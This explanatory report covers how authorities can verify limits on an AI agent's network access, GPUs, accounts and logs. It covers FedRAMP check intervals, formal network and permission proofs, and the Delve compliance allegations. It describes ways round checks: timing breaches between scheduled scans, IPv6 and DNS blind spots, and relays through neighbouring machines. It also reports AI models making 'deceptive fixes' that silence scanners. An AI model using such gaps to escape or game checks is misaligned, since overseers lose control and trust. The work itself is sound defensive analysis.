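| C | MUST, every 3 days | SHOULD, every 14 days | MUST, at least 2 | MUST |
| D | No figure set yet | SHOULD, every 7 days | MUST, at least 4 | MUST |

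A Class A provider that skips FedRAMP's own assessment must still meet the assessment requirements of the other audit it relies on. Rev5 requires a Class C provider to check its machines only once a month, while 20x requires checks ten times as often.

The search for drift runs less often than the status check and is never required, which seems odd. The status check tests whether known measures are in place and working. The search for drift is broader and covers any weakness in parts of the system likely to change. Either could reveal an open route to a third address, but only if the provider has written a check that would detect it.

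Both kinds of check may rely on samples. FedRAMP lets providers sample "effectively identical" resources when they look for weaknesses, unless that would make detection worse. But a machine with an extra route is no longer identical to the others, and the provider doesn't know this until it checks that machine. If one of 200 machines has the extra route and the provider checks 20 at random, it has a 10% chance of checking that one.

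The provider operates the software that runs all the frequent checks, and the outside assessor comes once a year. For the rest of the year, the authority still relies on the provider's reports without independent confirmation, although these reports are now more frequent and detailed.

### The chance of catching a short breach

The 1-in-24 chance that a daily check catches a one-hour lapse follows from a general formula. If checks of the present state come every $T$ days, and a breach lasting $d$ days starts at a random moment in the cycle, the chance that a check sees it is

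$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right).$$

This is because a check sees the breach only if the breach starts within the $d$ days before it, and those days make up a fraction $d/T$ of the cycle. For a route that stays open for six hours, $d$ is 0.25:

| Interval between checks | One six-hour opening | At least one of ten such openings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8% | 58% |
| 7 days | 3.6% | 30% |
| 30 days | 0.8% | 8% |

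The last column assumes that the openings come at unrelated times. Six hours is long enough to steal the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, which take up one terabyte when stored at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry about 2.7 terabytes in that time.

Frequent checks do much better against routes that somebody has opened and forgotten. No breach that lasts as long as the interval can slip between two checks, and on average a check finds a forgotten route after half an interval. That is 15 days with monthly checks and a day and a half with Class C's. (This assumes that the check covers every machine and works.)

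The second automated method required for Class C raises the odds of detecting short breaches only if it runs at a different time from the first. Two methods that both run at noon on the same day detect a six-hour breach 8% of the time, the same as one method alone, while two spaced evenly through the cycle detect it 17% of the time. Running both on the same schedule is still worthwhile if they work differently, for instance if one reads the firewall rules and the other tries to connect.

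A complete change log makes a much bigger difference. Its entries outlast the breach, so the length of the breach hardly matters. The chance of detection is $c \times r$, where $c$ is the share of relevant changes that the log captures and $r$ is the share of those that the reader recognises as breaches. If the log captures 95% of changes and the reader recognises 80% of them, the chance of detection is 76%, about nine times as high as with a snapshot every three days.

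The Consolidated Rules include one KSI for logging and monitoring changes, which even Class A providers must address, and another for "centralized, tamper-resistant logging". But a log of the control plane omits changes made elsewhere. An engineer can log in to a machine and alter its network settings directly, so the machine has to keep a log too. Neither log will show a change made outside the company's systems, such as when the owner of a permitted address turns it into a relay that fetches any web page.

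The odds for snapshots do not hold if an operator times its breaches around the checks, and under 20x the provider could do this because it runs the checks itself. If checks ran every three days, the provider could close a forbidden route an hour before each one and reopen it straight afterwards. The route would then be open for about 71 hours out of every 72, and no snapshot would catch it.

Checks at random times defeat this trick if the authority triggers them. They could come once every three days on average, with the time since the last check giving no clue about the next. The first such check would almost certainly find a route that is open 71 hours out of 72. However, the gaps between random checks are sometimes long. If the average gap is $T$, the chance of seeing a breach that lasts for time $d$ becomes $1 - e^{-d/T}$, so a forgotten route that stays open for three days would escape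 37% of the time. An authority could avoid this weakness by adding random checks to the fixed ones. FedRAMP's definition of "persistently" allows irregular timing, but the provider decides whether to use it. Random timing also does not stop an operator from falsifying the results, which can be done without knowing the schedule.

### What the AI companies' certificates cover

Will (2026) reported in November that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was the first company to earn a Class C certificate under the full 20x rules (*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Its listing has a status date of 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The three-day interval was not yet compulsory on that date, though Perplexity may have adopted it early.

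OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certificate from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B one. Both predate the Consolidated Rules, and FedRAMP's public marketplace has distinguished pilot certificates from full ones since 21 October 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Anthropic had applied but was not yet certified when Will wrote, and its application was among those for nearly 100 products. By then, FedRAMP had issued seven Class A certificates through 20x, but no full ones in Class B or D.

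An authority cannot infer from a 20x certificate that an AI system is cut off from the internet. Perplexity's certificate, for example, covers a product that searches the live web for federal employees, so the certified system has to fetch pages from an enormous number of addresses. The KSI permits this because it requires only "appropriate" limits on traffic.

FedRAMP exists to protect federal data, and it defines "federal customer data" as whatever an agency or its users supply to the service for processing or storage. A certificate applies to one packaged product within an assessed scope, and providers SHOULD apply all the KSIs to everything in that scope. A cluster that the same company uses for research may well be outside that scope.

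A certificate also does not cap the number of GPUs, and the KSIs may even encourage providers to keep spare capacity. One KSI requires a provider to keep reviewing whether its machines are "appropriately optimized for high availability and rapid recovery", which providers commonly achieve with spare machines that start automatically when demand rises. A company with a hard cap of 64 GPUs might have to explain to its assessor why it had so little in reserve.

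The certificate also doesn't cover what an agent may do. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had authorized. Kelley (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came weeks after one of those models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The attack doesn't contradict the certificate, because a service can protect an agency's files well while the model behind it does harm elsewhere.

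### Indicators for the four limits

An authority could borrow the form of the KSIs and write its own for the company whose agent may reach two outside addresses, use 64 GPUs, create no accounts and alter no logs. One possible set is:

| Limit | Indicator | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Every machine the agent can use reaches only addresses A and B, by any protocol, and neither address forwards requests elsewhere. | Read the network rules on every machine. | From each machine, try a third address over IPv4, over IPv6 and through name lookups. Ask A and B to fetch an outside page. |
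| GPUs | At most 64 GPUs work for the agent at any moment, across all accounts and providers. | Read the quota in every account. | Request more than 64 in total, and compare the daily peak with the cloud providers' records. |
| Accounts | No identity the agent can use, directly or through another program, can create or obtain a new credential. | Trace the permissions of each identity and of every script it can edit. | Try to create a user and an access key with the agent's identity. |
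| Logs | The agent cannot change, delete or switch off its logs. | Read the permissions and the lock on the log storage. | Write a test entry, try to delete it with the agent's identity, and look for it in a separate copy. |

These indicators leave out "appropriately", so an assessor can find that a company has failed them. They should also set a maximum interval between checks, and a company should not have the option of explaining why it hasn't met them. FedRAMP requires a provider to treat a failure of its detection process as a vulnerability in its own right, which is a good rule to copy. The authority could likewise count a missed check as a failed one, because otherwise letting the checking software crash would be the easiest way to hide a breach.

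To check the address limit, the authority could itself run the server at the third address, and any connection that arrived would prove a breach. If none arrived, the limit might be working, or the company might not have run the test. To check that the test program had run, the authority could supply a fresh random number each time and have the program return it through a permitted address. That would not show that the program had run on the agent's machine.

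The GPU indicator has to use peaks, because averages can hide periods of heavy use. A company that uses 128 GPUs for twelve hours and none for the next twelve averages 64. Covering all of the company's cloud accounts is harder. FedRAMP has a KSI for automatic, real-time inventories drawn from "authoritative sources", and a cloud provider's control plane is an excellent source for the accounts it hosts, but it has no information about accounts with competitors. To find those, the authority would have to look at the company's invoices or ask other cloud providers.

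FedRAMP's existing KSI on least privilege is similar to the account limit, since it allows each user or device access only to the resources "they need". But a company could argue that its agent needs to create accounts, perhaps to test a login page, and an assessor might agree. A flat prohibition avoids that argument but is harder to verify, because the inspector has to follow every indirect path.

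Finally, the authority has to decide what happens after a failed check. For Class C, FedRAMP recommends deadlines based on how much harm a weakness could do to agencies and how easily an attacker could exploit it. The deadline is 128 days for a weakness that attackers are unlikely to exploit and whose impact is rated 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. An outbound route to one extra address might well fall into that group, because it gives an outsider no obvious way in. But 128 days is far too long if the concern is that the agent will use the route to get out. A sensible rule would stop the agent until the company had closed the route.

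## Auditing infrastructure code: proving that a network has no route out

An agent may have a way out through a neighbouring machine even if an automated check confirms every day that its firewall permits only two outside addresses. To rule that out, an auditor has to consider how all the routes, firewall rules and permissions in the environment work together, and there are usually too many combinations to read or test one by one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses mathematical proof for this. A customer's network on AWS consists of settings in the control plane, so a program can read and analyse all of it. If the customer uses infrastructure as code, an auditor can examine the network before anyone builds it.

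### From source file to traffic

The dominant tool for infrastructure as code across several clouds is Terraform, according to Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas in *TerraProbe* (2026). The company with the four limits might enforce its address limit with these lines of Terraform:

```
resource "aws_security_group" "agent" {
  name   = "agent"
  vpc_id = aws_vpc.main.id

  egress {
    protocol    = "tcp"
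    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.10/32", "198.51.100.20/32"]
  }
}
```

A security group is a firewall that AWS places around individual machines, and it blocks any outgoing connection that no rule permits. The ending "/32" means exactly one address, and port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An auditor learns from this file and its history what the company intends, who changed the file and when, but not whether anyone has used it to build anything.

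Before Terraform changes a network, it produces a plan, which lists everything it is about to create, alter or delete. A second program can test the plan against written rules, a practice that engineers call policy as code. This rule is in the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used tool for the purpose:

```
package terraform

approved := {"203.0.113.10/32", "198.51.100.20/32"}

deny contains msg if {
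  some item in input.plan.resource_changes
  item.type == "aws_security_group"
  some rule in item.change.after.egress
  some address in rule.cidr_blocks
  not address in approved
  msg := sprintf("%s allows traffic to %s", [item.address, address])
}
```

The rule goes through the security groups in the plan and produces a message for every outgoing address that is not on the approved list. If an engineer adds "0.0.0.0/0", which stands for all IPv4 addresses, the message appears and the company's tools can stop the change. If the result is empty, the plan passes, as HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains. (HashiCorp develops Terraform.)

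A rule therefore also passes when it finds nothing to examine. The rule above doesn't check the separate field for IPv6 addresses, so an engineer could allow traffic to the entire IPv6 internet without triggering it. The plan may also lack values the rule needs. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial warns that the plan file omits some values, such as the results of functions that Terraform has not yet evaluated, so the rule would miss an address that Terraform works out only later.

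After Terraform applies the plan, its records show the auditor what it was meant to build. *RIVA* (2026) points out that bugs or inconsistencies in the provider's interface can create a component with missing or wrong settings without raising an error, so the auditor can't rely on success messages alone.

The live configuration, which the auditor gets by querying the control plane, can differ from the files in ways that are easy to overlook. If somebody starts a machine without naming a security group, it joins the network's default group. According to AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, that group initially allows all outgoing IPv4 traffic, and all outgoing IPv6 traffic if the network has an IPv6 address range. A machine in two groups can make any connection that either group permits. So if the agent's machine belongs to both "agent" and the default group, it can reach the whole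 internet, even though the Terraform file is correct and the live "agent" group matches it exactly.

Finally, the auditor can inspect traffic or attempt a connection to see whether the firewall blocks what its settings forbid. This can reveal gaps in what the firewall covers. For example, AWS security groups do not filter DNS lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS service, so an agent could send data out in those lookups even if every security group were set correctly. AWS sells a separate firewall that filters them.

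### How many faults scanners find

Most companies audit their infrastructure code with scanners, programs that contain dozens or hundreds of ready-made rules like the one above. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten popular scanners miss. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines, and its users also describe what they want in files. The researchers collected 79 security recommendations, mostly from published guidelines, and wrote 241 files, each secure except for one deliberate violation. A scanner got credit for a recommendation if it pointed to the right place in at least one file that violated it.

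The best scanner, KICS, detected 54.4% of the 79 problems. Checkov, from Palo Alto Networks, detected 38%, and the weakest scanner detected 24%. More rules did not reliably help, since the scanner with the most (262) detected only 43%. Five of the recommendations concerned network rules, the closest of them to a limit on egress. No scanner detected more than two of those five problems, and six detected none. The published scores imply that nearly all of KICS's alerts were correct, compared with only a little over half of those from the scanner with 262 rules.

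These figures come from default settings. A company can add its own rules, and would have to in order to check that traffic is limited to two named addresses, because no ready-made rule contains those addresses. But most of the planted faults came from published guidelines, which the makers of scanners have presumably read, so scanners may well catch a smaller share of more unusual faults.

Passing a scan also becomes less informative once it is the goal. Alsaid and colleagues gave AI models Terraform files with known security faults and asked for repairs. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the scanner's warning in 83.3% of 96 cases. For 14 repairs of real-world files, the researchers could compare the planned infrastructure before and after. They judged ten to be "deceptive fixes", which removed the warning but left the weakness. In the recurring example, a model rearranged a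 permission so that it no longer triggered the warning but still covered every resource. The sample is small, and the models are old and had only one attempt each. But a hurried engineer can do the same thing, and an auditor who sees only the clean scan will not notice.

### A proof that covers every packet

*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes a different method. Its tool, Tiros, builds one logical formula from a specification of how AWS networking behaves, a snapshot of the customer's network, and a question such as "can any machine be reached from the internet?" Tiros then passes the formula to a solver. One version of the specification has more than 240 rules.

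A solver either proves that a formula holds for all values of its variables or finds values for which it fails. AWS gives the example $x + y > x - y$, for which a solver quickly finds the counterexample $x = 5$, $y = -1$. If $y$ must be positive, the solver proves that the formula holds for all allowed values, without trying them one at a time.

The same reasoning works on a network small enough to do by hand. Machine M runs the agent and belongs to the security group above, which permits outside addresses A and B. Its routes lead to the internet. Machine T is an old build server that somebody created by hand in the default group, so its firewall permits all outgoing traffic. T's route table, which determines where its packets can go, has only routes inside the company's network. M may log in to T to fetch files. (The policy rule above allows this, because it examines only rules that name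 addresses.)

Let $d$ be an outside address, and define

- $f_M(d)$: M's firewall permits traffic to $d$, which is true only for A and B;
- $r_M(d)$: M has a route to $d$, which is always true;
- $L$: M can log in to T, which is true;
- $f_T(d)$: T's firewall permits traffic to $d$, which is always true;
- $r_T(d)$: T has a route to $d$, which is never true.

The agent can get data to $d$ directly or through T, so the limit fails if some $d$ other than A and B satisfies

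$$\bigl(f_M(d) \land r_M(d)\bigr) \lor \bigl(L \land f_T(d) \land r_T(d)\bigr).$$

The part before the "or" ($\lor$) is false because M's firewall permits no third address, and the part after it is false because T has no route to any outside address. This proves for all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses at once that no such $d$ exists.

Now an engineer gives T a route to the internet so that it can download an update. This makes $r_T(d)$ true for every $d$, and so the part after the "or" is true as well. A solver would return a counterexample such as 192.0.2.1, with the path from M through T to the internet. The added route reverses the result, although nobody changed the agent's machine, its firewall or the Terraform file. A scanner might flag T's open firewall, but it would also have flagged it before the change, when the firewall was harmless because T had no route out. *Cloud Resource Protection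 via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, a paper from Amazon, makes a similar criticism of tools that match patterns in access policies, which it describes as prone to both false alarms and misses.

Tiros can follow such chains to any length. One of its rules is that a machine can tunnel to another if it can log in to that machine directly or through a series of others. Tiros also accounts for ports and protocols. The simplified packet in the paper has 104 bits of addresses, ports and protocol, which makes about $2 \times 10^{31}$ possible packets, far too many to send.

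The proof is also fast. On 10,000 snapshots of customers' networks from December 2018, the quicker of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds. In most of the artificial tests it could handle 100,000 machines, though for one network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of distinct paths, the solver needed almost an hour. The proof applies only to the snapshot, and any later change could invalidate it, but at one or two seconds per run a company can repeat the proof after every change or, better, before it. Bridgewater Associates, a large hedge fund, worked with AWS on a system that proves, before deployment, that new network designs have no paths for stealing data. AWS uses Tiros to generate some of the evidence for its own payment-card audits.

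### Permissions as formulas

Whether an agent can create an account depends on permissions rather than routes, but a solver can analyze permissions too. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents Zelkova, which translates AWS access policies into logic for an SMT solver, a type of automated reasoning tool. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny actions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

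Suppose the agent's policy allows every action that begins with "iam:Create" and denies "iam:CreateUser". (IAM is AWS's service for managing identities.) Someone who searches the policy for "CreateUser" finds a prohibition and may be satisfied. As a formula, with $a$ for the requested action, the policy permits whatever satisfies

$$a \text{ begins with ``iam:Create''} \;\land\; a \neq \text{``iam:CreateUser''}.$$

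The action "iam:CreateAccessKey" satisfies this, so the agent can make itself a new key and the account limit is not in force.

Zelkova's basic operation compares two policies and decides whether the first permits anything that the second does not. An authority could write a reference policy that permits everything except creating credentials. If the solver proves that the agent's policy permits nothing beyond the reference policy, no request that the agent's policy allows can create a credential. The paper also has an example that most human readers would misread. A condition on a message queue appears to accept messages from only one source, but it applies only if the request names a source, so anyone who leaves the source out can write to the queue.

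By 2018 AWS was running Zelkova millions of times a day, and 99% of queries took less than 160 milliseconds. AWS's security team used it to scan all the company's internal accounts and automatically open a ticket for each violation. Zelkova sometimes returns "unknown" because the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle, and an auditor should count that result as a failed check.

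### The public tools and their gaps

AWS offers this technology in several products. Reachability Analyzer, which checks whether one component can reach another, uses the Tiros model, according to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. Network Access Analyzer searches for all paths of a forbidden kind, such as those that bypass the firewall. AWS extended both to its US government regions in October 2025, as it announced in *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025). IAM Access Analyzer covers permissions.

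Both network tools analyse only IPv4, so their results cover less than the worked example might suggest. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that if a machine has both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, the tool ignores the IPv6 ones. A network can therefore get a clean result while having an unrestricted IPv6 connection. An authority can close this gap by requiring that the agent's network have no IPv6 address range, which takes one query to check.

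AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) lists further gaps in the tool. It considers only TCP and UDP, the two most common transport protocols, and does not report paths that involve another account or another Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area). It makes a "best effort" to return a representative set of paths, and it doesn't follow very long or unusual ones. It also ignores the rules inside AWS's network firewalls, so it may err on the safe side by reporting a path that a firewall would block. Reachability Analyzer reads many of those rules but not lists of domain names, so it can't verify an address limit that the company enforces by name, for example by permitting only "api.example.com".

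Both tools trace packets. In the small network above, they could show that M can connect to T and that T can connect to the internet. But the agent would reach the internet by logging in to T and opening a new connection from there, so the auditor would have to combine the two results.

### Why a correct proof can mislead

A proof about a network does not cover what happens beyond the network's edge. The solver will correctly find no route to a third address even if the machine at address A is a relay that fetches any web page. The snapshot also omits any undeclared accounts the company has with AWS or another provider.

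The solver's proof also depends on AWS's firewalls behaving as the specification states. A flaw in the software that enforces the rules could let packets through even when every setting is correct. The specification might also be wrong, since people wrote its rules to describe a large system that keeps changing. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) shows how to look for this kind of error in a similar tool. The method takes a configuration, obtains the resulting routes from a simulator or emulator, and uses a solver to check whether the tool's model of the network could produce the same routes. If it could not, the model has ruled out something that happens. This is the dangerous mistake for an auditor, because the agent may use a route that the model rules out. The opposite mistake, where the model accepts routes that never occur, mostly causes false alarms.

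Auditors can run a version of this test with little effort by attempting connections. If the proof shows no route to a third address but a connection from the agent's machine succeeds, the model, the snapshot or the firewall is wrong. Neither the proof nor a few dozen such attempts can replace the other.

An authority would also rely heavily on AWS, which wrote the model and runs the firewalls it describes. *CloudSec* (2023) notes that Zelkova is not open source and presents an alternative that anyone can inspect and run. An authority could use it to repeat a check of permissions with software AWS did not write, although the settings would still come from AWS. Trusting AWS about its own firewalls is probably reasonable, because millions of customers depend on them. Relying on the cloud provider is harder to accept when it is also the AI company being checked.

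People can also mistranslate the declaration when they encode it for the solver. If somebody encodes "no outbound internet access" as "no outbound web traffic", the proof may be valid even though other traffic can still leave the network. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) is about automating this translation for safety properties on AWS. An authority with only a handful of limits could have two people encode each one independently and compare the results.

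### Detecting and reversing drift

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) explains that engineers bypass the files because emergency fixes and experiments are far quicker to make in the provider's console than through a new deployment. The team that maintains the code may not know when or why a change happened.

Comparing the live settings with the files works well for a component that the files describe completely. Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, can take over a network's default security group, delete all its rules and create only those in the code. Any rule that somebody adds outside the code then appears as a difference. But a comparison that starts from the files misses any component they don't mention. Somebody created machine T by hand, so its new route would not appear as drift. To find T, the program has to start from the control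 plane's full inventory and look for components that aren't in the code.

The comparison also misses a third address if an engineer adds it to the files, so the authority should keep a fingerprint of the approved files and require a new approval whenever the fingerprint changes.

Large companies get so many drift alerts that their staff stop reading them. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, sorted changes into four levels of severity and tested the method on more than 150 Terraform workspaces on AWS. Filtering by severity removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the changes that mattered for security. If a company had 1,000 alerts, 100 of them important, the filter would leave 270 to read and hide six of the important ones. That trade-off suits a security team, but not an authority that cares about four particular limits. General severity ratings can also differ greatly from the authority's priorities.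 Palo Alto Networks' *AWS Security Group allows unrestricted egress traffic misconfiguration detected in code* describes a scanner rule for the fault that would give the agent a route out, but rates it as low severity. Alerts about any change to a declared limit should bypass such filters.

Software can also undo drift. AWS Config, a service that records settings and tests them against rules, includes the rule *vpc-default-security-group-closed*, which reports a violation if a default security group permits any traffic in or out. AWS (2026) provides a matching script that deletes all the rules from such a group. Some of AWS Config's checks run whenever a setting changes, so they can catch a breach that begins and ends between scheduled checks.

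Automatic restoration shortens a breach but does not prevent it. If the repair takes five minutes, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 37.5 gigabytes in that time, enough for the weights of a fairly large model. The repair also removes the evidence from the live network, so the company has to keep a record of what it reversed. An engineer dealing with an outage may also switch the restoration off because it keeps deleting the emergency fix. The authority should therefore treat a change to the restoration software as a change to the limit.

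### The repository or the live control plane

An authority could ask the company for access to its infrastructure code repository or for an account that can read the settings in the live control plane. The repository is better for understanding the environment because it records the reasons for each change and who approved it. It also lets the authority object to a change before it takes effect. But it is much weaker against deception than the live settings, because a company can keep a flawless repository and build the real environment from something else.

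If the authority has read access to the control plane and sends queries from its own computer, AWS answers it directly, so the company cannot edit the answers. The access has to cover every account the company has with AWS, or at least every account in the organisation through which it manages them. If the company blocks some queries, the authority can see that they were refused.

Read-only access is not enough to run the proofs in Reachability Analyzer, because a user has to create a path and start an analysis. The authority would need permission for those actions or would have to copy the settings into its own tool. It should save the results, because AWS deletes each analysis after 120 days.

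A company could reasonably object that the account would show the authority how its defences are arranged, and a thief who stole the authority's password could use that information to plan an attack. One compromise is to let the authority read networks, permissions and machine counts but not stored data, and only for the accounts that could affect the agent. However, the authority has to see the full list of accounts to judge which ones those are.

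If the authority can have only one of the two, live access is the better choice, because a limit is in force only if it holds in the running system. The authority should also ask for the control plane's change log, to catch breaches that occur between queries.

### The GPU cap and the ban on new accounts

Checking the GPU cap takes only arithmetic. Open Policy Agent's tutorial tests plans that create servers and auto-scaling groups, which add and remove machines as demand changes. A similar rule could count GPUs. Suppose a group's file sets a normal size of eight machines and a maximum of twelve, and each machine has eight GPUs. The normal size gives 64 GPUs, which complies with the cap, but the group can grow to 96 without anyone changing a file. The rule should therefore count the maximum. It should also add up the GPUs across all of the company's projects, because each project has its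 own plan, and two plans for 40 GPUs each would both pass even though together they exceed the cap.

The auditor can count the running machines by querying the live control plane for every account and Region. The log of machines starting and stopping is more useful, because the auditor can use it to calculate the highest number that ran at once since the last visit. AWS can also refuse requests above a quota, but it sets quotas separately for each account and Region. The quotas also count virtual processors instead of GPUs, so the same quota can allow more GPUs on one type of machine than on another. These checks don't cover chips that the company rents elsewhere.

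The account limit suits automated proof better. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes one check that a policy grants none of the actions on a given list, and another that a revised policy grants no new access. The company could run the first check on the agent's policy before deployment, listing every action that creates a user, password or key. The second would catch any later change that widens the agent's permissions, including through actions not on the list.

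Both checks examine a policy in a file, but an agent's actual permissions depend on all the policies that apply to it and all the roles it can assume, which are visible in the live control plane. IAM Access Analyzer can evaluate several policies together, but AWS describes this feature as covering access to certain storage and database services, not permission to create accounts. The analyzer's default is right for an audit, because it reports a problem when it cannot determine whether an outsider has access (AWS, *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*).

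An administrator's script that the agent can edit is harder to check, because the agent's own policy may contain no forbidden action. An auditor can treat this like the path through machine T. If the agent can edit the script and the script can create a user, then the agent can create a user. A solver could follow such chains given a list of every script and who can edit it, but some of that information is in code repositories and on the machines themselves, outside the control plane.

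The company's files and AWS's settings do not cover accounts on other people's websites. If address A has a sign-up page, the agent may be able to register there with an ordinary web request, which the firewall allows and AWS's permissions do not control. The auditor has to try registering from the agent's environment to find out.

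## Delve: compliance evidence alleged to be fabricated

An authority that queries the control plane directly gets its answers from the cloud provider. Most outsiders who ask about a company's security instead get an auditor's report, and a third company's software has often gathered the evidence for it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells such software, of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them, but Delve denies the accusations.

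### Software between the company and its auditor

A compliance-automation platform uses a program called a collector to read settings in the customer's cloud accounts, with the customer's permission. These settings include firewall rules and lists of administrators. The platform matches each setting to a requirement in a standard, shows on a dashboard whether it passes, and gives the auditor access to the results. This can replace dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, which appeared a month before the accusations. The article reports that there are dozens of vendors, some of which promise results within weeks or even hours.

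Many of their customers want a SOC 2 report. For this report, a company describes its system and lists its own security controls, and an accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. A SOC 2 report therefore covers a declared limit only if the company has listed it as a control. A company that had promised to use at most 64 GPUs could receive a report that finds no problems and never mentions GPUs.

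Most platform vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the report, so some refer their customers to firms that can. Assessors already have a conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them, and referrals can make it worse because an auditor who annoys a platform may lose hundreds of fees instead of one client's. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts in which the platform sets the audit fee or the deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence.

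### The allegations

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) wrote as someone who worked for a Delve customer and had compared experiences with people at other customers. From personal experience, DeepDelver alleged that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three ready-made security incidents and a risk assessment with ten standard risks, all of which the customer could accept with a click. DeepDelver also said that the platform marked security training, background checks and laptop checks as passed for some employees who had not done them, and that a public web page listing the customer's security measures was complete before the customer had done any work.

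The author's company paid $6,000, down from an opening offer of $15,000, for a package that was supposed to include a SOC 2 report, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in). Even if the whole price had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. According to the post, the company got only an automated scan.

The rest of the post analyses several hundred draft reports, which the author says leaked in December 2025 through a spreadsheet that anyone could open. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related charge that conclusions existed before the observation period had ended.

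The post's most striking figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 files share the same text, counts files that contain one stock sentence about security software on employees' devices. It does not measure how similar the reports are as a whole. Companies that adopt the same list of controls will naturally share such stock sentences.

The repeated test results are harder to explain. The files included 259 Type II reports, each covering three months. By DeepDelver's count, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test one control because no significant changes to key staff or their roles had occurred. Suppose that 90% of companies go three months without such a change, which seems generous for startups. The chance that 259 unrelated companies all do so is

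$$0.9^{259} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-12}.$$

Even if the probability were 99% for each company, the chance of the same result at all 259 would be only about 7%. All 259 files also gave the same reason for not testing the control on security incidents, with the same missing verb ("because there no security incidents reported"). If the count is right and the files are genuine, someone almost certainly copied these results. This doesn't show whether an auditor later replaced them.

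### Delve's reply

Delve answered on 20 March, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it does not issue reports. It says it collects information, gives auditors access to a dashboard and provides a draft report for the customer to edit, after which licensed auditors "independently test controls" and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve says that its report templates come from auditors and that standard lists of controls make overlapping text normal. It describes the board minutes and other forms as starting points that customers must review and change. It also rejects the claim that its product lacks automation, citing more than 120 automated integrations.

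Delve agrees that a draft exists before the auditor's tests. The dispute is over what the draft contained and whether the auditors then did the testing. Standard controls explain why two reports list the same measures, but not why the reports for 259 companies describe the same uneventful three months. Placeholder text in an unfinished draft could explain that, although a draft that already contains a favourable result makes it easy for an auditor to sign without testing. The best way to settle the dispute would be to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' notes of what they tested.

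Delve's chief executive went further in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologising to customers for the inconvenience and writing that the company had grown fast and fallen short of its own standard. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The company offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, and promised clearer labels on its templates. It still maintained that it "does not fake evidence". These steps don't amount to an admission, since a company might take them either because the accusations were true or because its customers were worried.

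The chief executive also called the leak a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and accused the author of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. If he is right about the attack, the author's motives deserve suspicion, but the leaked documents could still be genuine. The chief executive's statement identifies the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own.

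As of early December 2026, no official action against Delve had been confirmed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 work, has tightened its supervision of auditors without naming the company. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect samples of their work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has warned reviewers since May 2026 that one SOC 2 file is often too few. When reviewers see warning signs, they may compare several files, often about five, from different partners at the firm. The work counts as "nonconforming" if the firm's reports and tests are identical because its audits were not designed around each client's risks.

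Comparing five reports should expose a crude template, but it would be much less effective against someone who uses a language model to word each fabricated report differently. In November the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria for 2027, with comments open until mid-January.

### Where false evidence could enter

The same chain could carry evidence about a declared limit. Suppose the company whose agent may reach only two outside addresses uses a compliance platform to prove it:

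| Stage | What should happen | How a false result could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Live system | The control plane holds the firewall rules for the agent's machines. | The company connects a tidy account to the platform and leaves out the one the agent uses. |
| Collector | A program reads the rules from the control plane. | A form accepts an old or edited screenshot instead. |
| Platform | Software compares the rules with the two approved addresses. | A template fills in the answer, or somebody marks the check as passed. |
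| Auditor | The auditor tests the limit independently. | The auditor signs a draft without testing. |
| Report | The report describes the test and its result. | The text comes from another client's report, or leaves the limit out. |
| Regulator | An official compares the report with the declaration. | The official accepts a report that is out of date or covers a different system. |

No later stage corrects an error automatically. If the collector receives an edited screenshot, the platform can process it perfectly and the auditor can quote it accurately, but the error remains. The auditor or the regulator can catch such errors by collecting some of the evidence again from the live system.

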